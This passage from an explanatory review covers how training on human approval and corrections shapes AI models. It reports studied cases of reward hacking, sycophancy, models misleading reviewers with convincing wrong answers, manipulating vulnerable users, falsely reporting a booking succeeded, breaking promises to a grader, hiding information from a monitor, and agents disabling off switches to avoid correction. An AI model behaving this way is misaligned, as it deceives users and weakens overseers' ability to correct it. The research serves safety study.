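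The same report describes clearer cases of reward hacking, with an AI judge in place of a person. One early reward gave the most credit to correct answers that sounded confident and less to correct answers that sounded hesitant. The judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this, so Reflection switched to a simpler reward. In another early run, the model's conversation scores on a separate test rose and then collapsed as it exploited its reward model. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks because it believes only fresh labels on the current model's outputs can reliably show that a reward has drifted from what people prefer. For the final model, the automatic judge predicted that people would prefer Beam's answers to a rival model's 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred them 56.3% of the time.

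### Faults that people like

People can approve of a response even when its faults are easy to see. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

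The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that each may have contributed to the problem when combined. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Of the clicks, OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and that this "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison with a model trained without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much they mattered. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was less specific and blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

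Users' approval also helped the update pass its final review. Before a release, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at measures such as thumbs clicks and side-by-side preferences. The users in this test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The good result was weak evidence that the update was safe to release, because the test relied partly on clicks, which had also helped to train the update.

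### Wrong answers that look right

Reviewers may want correct answers and still reward wrong ones, because they can't check everything in the time they have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. The 45 reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer or ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

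The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of the same kind of answer and argument, and the other was trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The last two columns of the table cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
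|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approvals were mistakes. On the questions, the trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence.

The programming result shows how a reward can teach a model to match reviewers' habits. Reviewers in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote, even though it had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made reviewers depend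 more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the reviewer and the original model's program did not, although the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers instead trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

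These were 7-billion-parameter models that nobody would use for such tasks today, and the programming reward imitated reviewers instead of using their actual verdicts. But the reviewers had an easier job in one respect than people who use approval interfaces, because even three minutes is several times longer than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically spent on a permission prompt.

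### Different behaviour for different users

A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, but users often reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a model can learn to use this information. They trained Llama 3 8B with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users discussed problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and only 2% of them gave positive feedback when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The trained model encouraged it in those users and responded appropriately to the rest.

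Even 2% of users can have this effect if the model can recognise them from what they write. Suppose they give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns 0.96 on average, while one that gives each user the response they reward earns 1. The difference is only 0.04 when averaged over all users, but it is 2 points in every conversation with the vulnerable group, so training on those conversations pushes the model to behave differently with them. The result held even when the simulated users' descriptions no longer said that they were gullible.

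Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, because almost nothing in them resembled the conversations in which it misbehaved.

Another of the paper's experiments resembles Lang and colleagues' case of the hidden error message. An assistant tried to book a flight or another ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's response, and they tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned an error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in data from safety training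 didn't help much either, even when it made up three-quarters of the data.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users' feedback was often unrealistic, and they designed many of the settings so that harmful replies earned the highest reward. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this. The experiments show what training could do with such feedback, but not how common it is. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment on whether training can cause harm even without bad feedback. It repeatedly updates a model on feedback from simulated users who only praise it or state harmless preferences about style, and who accept refusals without objection.

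### From a habit to a model of the grader

Training can produce all the behaviour described so far, such as a habit of asking questions or reporting success, just by making rewarded outputs more likely, without the model representing who is judging it. A model could also learn to work out what its grader wants and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its users want whenever the grader and the users want the same thing.

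The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy might learn that the automatic grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double, while another learned the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks they were taught the grader prefers, their beliefs about the grader are driving their behaviour.

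Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When two of those other authorities conflicted, the results changed much less during training.

Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

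| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like the better model.

This is only indirect evidence about approval interfaces, because the grading was automated and involved no users. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. If training on approvals had the same effect, a model's behaviour could depend on what it believed the reviewer would see, but the study didn't test this.

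### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores the data. But they argue that the model is less likely to get away with it. Cheating on a benchmark earns a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw to fix.

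There is some evidence that they do. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks to get a better reward. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* gives an example from the training tasks of a later model, which recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. Real projects rarely have part of the answer left in a cache, so training on real work avoids many shortcuts of this kind.

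However, Jackson and colleagues assume that the reward captures what users want, and it didn't in either of Composer's hacks. The users were real, but the training data omitted invalid calls and the reward did not account for unwritten code. Any annoyance users felt did not make up for those gaps, and Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring.

The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the code doesn't run or the agent has changed the wrong file, the user will probably complain or undo the edit in time to affect the reward.

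A model can be rewarded for faulty work before the fault appears. Suppose users keep 90% of an agent's quick fixes for the first hour, but 30% of those fail within a month. They keep only 80% of its more careful fixes, which take longer to read, but none of those fail. If the reward is +1 for a fix that users keep and −1 for one they reject, the quick fixes average 0.8 and the careful ones 0.6, even though only 63% of the quick fixes last, compared with 80% of the careful ones.

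Cursor could wait before calculating the reward, but it also wants fresh data. With a new version every five hours, a bug that appears after a week may come from a model more than 30 versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such old data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Users can't penalize a fault they haven't discovered. If an assistant falsely reports that it booked a flight, the user may click thumbs up and only find out at the airport. Real users are no better than simulated ones at catching this when they give the rating, since neither can see the failed tool call.

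When users like a model's fault, their approval is part of the problem. The GPT-4o update did well with the people who tried it before release because they liked how it behaved. Wider use exposed it as too agreeable. OpenAI says that it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that the problem was clear within about two days of the full release. Users can therefore help a company discover this fault even when their average rating rewards it.

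Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This should help when the result is easy to check. But a longer task involves more work that the user never sees, and one approval at the end may cover hundreds of steps.

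## Do models learn to avoid being corrected?

Suppose the assistant drafts the supplier email with the date 15 May, the person changes it to 14 May and sends the email, and the delivery goes smoothly. A developer who rewards good results must decide whether to reward the model's draft or the email the person sent.

In the table, an email sent with the right date scores 1, an email sent with the wrong date scores 0, and the person catches nine out of ten wrong dates.

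| Text that gets the credit after a correction | Average reward for "14 May" | Average reward for "15 May" |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | 1 | 0.9 |
| The sent email | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

If the draft gets the credit, the wrong date scores almost as well as the right one, because the person usually fixes it. Training then does little to improve the dates, and the model will get them wrong when nobody is checking. If the sent email gets the credit, the model learns the right date. If neither text gets the credit, the averages are still correct, but the figure for 15 May comes only from the few errors the person missed. Training never penalises the nine-tenths that the person fixed, just as Composer's invalid tool calls went unpenalised when Cursor discarded those examples.

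The developer could also give a draft a partial reward, say 0.5, when the person had to correct it. This works if a draft with a missed error earns 0. But if the reward is based on the person's response, that draft earns 1, the same as a correct one. A draft with a wrong date then earns an average of 0.55 if the person catches 90% of such errors, and 0.75 if the person catches half. Training favours avoiding correction whenever a missed error earns more than a corrected one.

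### Credit when someone overrides a robot

Robotics researchers face the same choice when a person or a safety system overrides a robot. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to log an action that a safety check has replaced: the original action, the original with a penalty, the replacement, or both actions. In the paper's tests on a simulated pendulum and a drone, adding a penalty improved training. The check was mathematical and, unlike human reviewers, never passed an unsafe action, so a robot could avoid the penalty only by choosing actions that the check could verify as safe.

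Training methods differ in how they use human overrides. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two methods: RLIF, which gives a negative reward at the moment a person takes over, and HIL-SERL, which stores the person's corrective actions as training examples. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that a driving system can come to rely on corrections and need more of them, so it applies a small penalty at only the first step of each intervention. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does the same, on the grounds that the human's driving after that point deserves no penalty.

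Rewarding corrections can have the opposite side effect. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a bonus for the actions a person takes while correcting it. Many learning methods estimate an action's value partly from the value of what follows, so the bonus can spread back to the mistake that prompted the correction. If a reward counts for 90% of its value one step earlier, a bonus of 1 could add up to 0.9 to the value of the mistake. *Q-OIL* prevents this by keeping two estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, while the other leaves it out and supplies the values of later steps.

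Their data also suggest that a penalty at the moment of takeover may fall on the wrong action. The eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while. The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. People's corrections were often poor, so the text or action a person substitutes isn't always worth copying.

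### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to stop interruptions from changing what an agent learns. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it gets no reward for that trip. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner considers the outside work more important. Orseau and Armstrong note that leaving the interrupted trips out of the data is also likely to introduce a bias.

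The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents the paper's method as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of designing agents that accept correction. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. It treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A shutdown then counts as an action imposed on the agent, not as part of its environment.

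Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the idea to any process that changes an agent's actions. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. It assumes that the action the policy picks is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action version adds a function $\mathcal{P}_A$, which gives the probability that action $a$ happens in situation $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. The executed policy is then

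$$\dot\pi(a\mid s)=\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid \pi,s)$$

If a model writes 15 May in half its drafts and a person catches nine in ten of those drafts, the date has a probability of 50% under the policy and 5% under the executed policy.

A learning method has an "adversarial state incentive" if it favours policies that steer the agent towards situations with fewer such corrections, and an "adversarial policy incentive" if it favours policies that escape correction at the current step. Neither term implies that the agent resents being corrected.

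### Three objectives, different responses

Langlois and Everitt show that the response depends on what the learning method optimises. Some methods, such as evolution strategies, search for the policy with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that get the most reward. Any correction that lowers the reward counts against a policy, so these methods create both incentives.

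Q-learning instead estimates the value $Q$ of each action in each situation:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The equation uses the maximum because Q-learning treats the agent as free to take the best next action, whatever a supervisor would do. Since $\mathcal{P}_A$ is not in the equation, the solution is the same with or without corrections, and Q-learning gives the agent neither incentive. In the warehouse, Q-learning calculates the value of a trip outside as if the robot always came back with a box.

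Sarsa, a related method, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. If the software draws that action from the agent's own policy, Sarsa ignores corrections, as Q-learning does. If the software instead uses the action actually taken, the value of each situation includes the corrections that tend to follow. The agent then has an incentive to avoid situations where it tends to be corrected, but not to escape correction at the current step. Orseau and Armstrong had already proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not, but becomes so when the next action is drawn from the agent's own policy. The proofs require that interruptions leave the agent enough chances to try every action.

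Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small artificial task. An agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In both, it can either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real work, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The averages below follow from these rules.

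| Method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Sarsa with own next action | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with executed next action | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

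Each method reached the same policy in all 100 runs, though evolution strategies needed far more training. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring modifications to its actions isn't always good for an agent. In two other toy tasks, agents trained with Q-learning left an off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later moves mostly random. Agents trained with evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing what to record. If the log contains the action the agent picked before the whisky altered it, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky. An approval interface involves the same choice. Logging the model's draft makes the person's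 correction part of the environment, while logging the sent text treats the correction as a change to the model's action.

### Which case do language models resemble?

None of these experiments used a language model, so any comparison with one is an inference. Policy gradient training normally credits the tokens that the model wrote. If a developer pairs those tokens with the reward received after a correction, training raises the total reward, including whatever the corrections add or subtract. This most resembles the first objective, which has both incentives. A model that writes single emails has no later situations to steer towards, so only the incentive at the current step remains. An agent that earns one reward for a task with hundreds of steps could have both incentives.

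Training a model on people's final texts is closer to ignoring corrections, because no reward depends on whether anyone had to make one. Penalising the model for how much people edit its text, by contrast, penalises correction itself.

The theory is least clear when a developer uses a policy gradient method but credits the reward to the text the person substituted. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, on a choice between actions worth 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that tended to execute actions the policy rated unlikely. REINFORCE earned −0.54 on average, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other methods, and left the explanation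 to later work.

A model with an incentive to avoid correction won't necessarily learn to do so. The theory describes where training ends up if it runs long enough and the model tries enough alternatives. When people reliably notice errors, the easiest way for a model to avoid correction is to get the answer right.

### Approval as a safer target than results

Some safety researchers think that approval is a better target than results, provided the overseer judges each step before the results are known. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. At each step, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. An action that reduces the overseer's control gets a high rating only if the overseer would approve of it. Christiano expected an apathetic overseer to end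 up with an agent that works half-heartedly, which is easier to notice and fix than one that pursues the wrong goal. He also recognised that an agent might find actions that the overseer would rate highly only by misunderstanding them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $i$ with its own reward and all the later ones, whereas MONA credits it with two quantities available at that step:

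$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i+r^A_i$$

The immediate reward is $r^I_i$, and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Suppose an assistant summarises the supplier's messages and then writes the email. Ordinary training rewards a summary that leaves out a doubt about the date if the person later approves the confident email based on it. With MONA, the reward for the summary depends only on a reviewer's judgement of it.

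MONA targets what the researchers call multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would earn alone. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It can still have an incentive to influence the approval it gets at the current step, so MONA doesn't solve sycophancy or other problems that can occur within a single reply.

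### What MONA achieved and what it costs

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old language model.

In the first setting, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy, and its code did badly on a separate, thorough set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

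Another task was to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the rewritten applications conveyed nationality without mentioning it, and a monitor missed this. The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as a model can be without using nationality.

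A model can learn to hide something from a monitor even when the monitor never penalises it. The team's later post, *MONA three month later*, describes a run in which the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality indirectly, which suggests that the monitor's penalty was not the reason it hid the information. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model unlikely to mention nationality.

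The third setting was a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more reward by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the team's published data for a neural network agent. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

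These benefits depend on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each summary on the result of a loan decision by a fixed copy of the model, and the reward hacking came back. They describe a range of options. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In the next safest, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be without seeing what follows. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. At the other extreme, the overseer bases approval on the final result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

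MONA's drawback is that it rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. More generally, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that training on step-by-step rewards is sure to produce the best final result only if every action that leads to a worse result gets a lower total score than the best action. An overseer's forecasts will sometimes violate this condition. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised more monitoring instead.

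Heath's follow-up replaced the grid world's perfect overseer with a learned one, which is closer to what a company would have. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the approval score was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

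### An informed verdict on each step

Approval-directed agents and MONA both need someone to judge each step on its merits. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A single approval after hundreds of steps does not meet that requirement.

A permission prompt has the right form, since the person judges one action before it happens. But routine clicks on "Allow" contain little information, and a person who approves a command without understanding it hasn't predicted its effects. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that AI systems ask for approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "Okay". Evaluating smaller steps doesn't guarantee better judgement either. The textbook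 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if step-by-step rewards favour steps that merely look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Reviewers who wait to see how things turned out before giving a verdict can catch a bug that appears a week later or a flight that the assistant never booked. One proposal for reducing sycophancy is to show people a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. But Farquhar and colleagues argue against basing approval on outcomes for future systems that people can't fully understand, because doing so restores the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. They would rather collect forecasts and use other methods to help people spot faults within a single step.

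## How can an interface and its log be designed to give a better signal?

### Separate buttons for separate meanings

People who have only one way to give feedback will use it for everything they want to express. In the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal at MIT studied this with Sophie, a simulated robot that learns to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. A trainer watches the robot act and uses the mouse to send it rewards between −1 and +1. The learning algorithm treats each reward as a judgment of what the robot has just done. But *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, found that people also used rewards to guide the robot, for instance by pointing out an object it should use next. They gave more positive rewards than negative ones, perhaps as encouragement.

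If the robot has just put down a spoon and the trainer rewards the bowl to suggest using it, the algorithm applies the reward to putting down the spoon. The researchers therefore added a second control that let trainers right-click an object to tell the robot to choose its next action from those involving that object. With both controls, people taught the task in roughly half as many actions. Cleaner rewards explain only part of the improvement, because the guidance control also reduced the number of actions the robot had to try. In later work, a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to use the reward to encourage the robot. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* concludes that an agent designed around these habits learns faster and better.

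Permission prompts mix meanings in a similar way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that they distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. A prompt could go further and offer four answers:

| Button | What a developer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Allow | The person let this action go ahead |
| Not this action | The agent may look for another route to the same goal |
| Not this approach | The agent should drop the other routes as well |
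| I'll do it myself | Nothing about whether the action was right |

If someone answers a request to read a password file with "Not this approach", the agent shouldn't then ask to print the same passwords from somewhere else. Offering several kinds of refusal makes the prompt longer, and people already skim short ones. Many may click whichever refusal comes first, and a careless click would then be logged as a specific reason for refusing. Salerno and colleagues based their recommendation on interviews and a survey, and did not test such a prompt.

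### Asking for a correction only when it is worth the effort

An interface doesn't have to request the same kind of feedback every time. Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trained a second neural network to decide what a translation system should ask for. For each German sentence and draft English translation, this "regulator" could request a full correction, request a marking of the correct words, or have the system train on its own draft. Another version could also skip the sentence. The regulator's reward was

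$$r=\frac{\Delta}{c+\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ is the improvement in translation quality after the update, $c$ is the human effort, counted in characters edited or words clicked, and $\alpha$ is a small fixed cost, which the researchers set to 1.

This reward strongly favours feedback that takes little human effort. In the paper's examples, one correction took 59 character edits and one marking took 9 clicks, while training on the system's own draft (self-training) took no human effort. To earn the same reward as self-training, the marking would have to improve the system 10 times as much, and the correction 60 times as much. The regulator with these three options mostly chose self-training.

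Asking only for corrections eventually raised BLEU by 0.6 points on held-out sentences, but took 417,000 character edits. On a separate test set, the regulated systems gained 0.4 to 0.5 points with as little as a twenty-third of the effort. The researchers also applied regulators trained on TED talks to literary books without further training. On the books, the three-option regulator did better than corrections alone, possibly because the published translations were too free to be good targets.

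However, the regulator behaved much like a simple rule that, 75% of the time, picks the type of feedback with the best record and otherwise picks another type at random. It had found a good mix of feedback types, which a company could also find by trial and error, but it had not learned which sentences needed a correction. Kreutzer and Riezler simulated all the feedback from reference translations, so they couldn't test whether people would tolerate requests that kept switching between types of feedback. Rewarding immediate improvement also lowered final quality somewhat.

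Choosing questions this way creates a new selection problem. If the edit box appears only on drafts that the software flags as doubtful, the edits will make the model look worse than it is, so the log has to record why the box appeared.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

If each kind of feedback has different weaknesses, combining several might avoid the worst of them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ten simulated environments with walking robots, a robot arm and cars. Software used the true rewards to generate six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good certain kinds of situation were, and comparisons of such descriptions. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind, then averaged their predictions.

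Averaging the reward models matched the best single kind of feedback in one environment, but in another it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Averaging gives a poor reward model the same weight as a good one. Weighting each model by its confidence did not reliably fix this, perhaps because the confidence estimates were inaccurate. Preliminary tests suggested that a well-chosen subset works better than all six. Adding two losses from the same edits had similarly mixed results in Misra and colleagues' experiment.

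Checking each reward model separately doesn't show which ones to keep. In the Ant environment, the reward models' scores closely tracked the true rewards, but the robots trained on them did poorly. In Humanoid, the scores tracked the true rewards less well, but the robots did nearly as well as an expert. A developer therefore has to train a model on each combination to see whether it works, which is expensive. The study used no human feedback and no language models. Descriptions did best overall and withstood noise well, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

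Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, a tool for running such comparisons with people. Researchers can switch each kind of feedback and each part of the screen on or off, and the tool converts every response into a common format. The paper proposes using it to measure how the quality of feedback depends on its type, the task, the stage of training, and the person's knowledge and effort. The tool displays recordings of simulated agents, so it would need new screens for emails or shell commands.

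### Keeping corrections as rules

A company can also act on a correction without changing any weights. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns users' comments into written rules for a coding agent, whereas CIPHER has to infer preferences from edits. A language model looks for lasting corrections in each message, supports every proposed rule with the user's own words and decides where the rule applies. The system stores a project rule if someone says "in this project, do not add new dependencies", but stores nothing if they ask for the same thing for one task only. When a new comment changes an old rule, the system revises that rule instead of adding a contradictory one.

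TellOnce then tries to write an automatic check for each rule. A model generates three to nine test cases, and a separate call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if those labels match the expected answers and the check gets every case right. During later tasks, it can block an action or send work back for revision. If the system can't produce a reliable check, the agent still receives the rule as guidance.

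Zhou and colleagues tested this on two sets of tasks: ClawArena, where agents work with changing information, and travel planning from MemoryArena. Three simulated users corrected the agents on some tasks. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without corrections. The table shows how often the agents' responses broke at least one of the user's preferences.

| Tasks and model | No memory | Relevant rules in the prompt | Rules and checks |
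|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Putting the rules in the prompt brought nearly all the improvement on travel planning. On ClawArena, the checks lowered the violation rate by another 15 to 16 percentage points for every model. The agents completed their tasks about as well as they did with other memory systems. But learning and checking rules takes extra model calls, and the comparison did not give every system the same amount of computation. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the checks can produce wrong results and that simulated users are more predictable than real ones.

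Rules avoid some of the problems of training on comments. Their scope is explicit, one user's preference doesn't affect anyone else, and people can delete a rule that is wrong. But their limited scope also means they don't improve the underlying model, so if an assistant often misreads delivery dates, each customer has to correct it separately.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that combines readable rules with learning from approvals. A developer can write a strict rule, such as never changing files in a certain folder, and the software enforces it whatever the model proposes. The developer's approvals and refusals also train a small classifier, separate from the language model, that decides when the agent must ask. The classifier scores each proposed action using 13 features, such as the action's size and how often the developer has refused similar ones. In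 the paper's demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 need approval. The developer can inspect these settings and withdraw trust from one area of the code without resetting the rest.

The evaluation was very small, with 11 changes to a program, invented approval histories and one run per condition. For a cautious developer, an AI judge decided that four changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did.

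Hedwig's classifier treats repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, an assumption that Salerno and colleagues warn against. When a developer approves at least 90% of proposals, the system infers that they want fewer check-ins. By Anthropic's counts, Claude Code's users approve at least 93% of permission prompts, so many would probably meet that threshold, including people who have stopped reading the prompts. Hedwig keeps some safeguards, such as strict rules and extra scrutiny of security-sensitive files. It also tracks how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help separate trust from fatigue, but Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

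### Recording the screen and varying it at random

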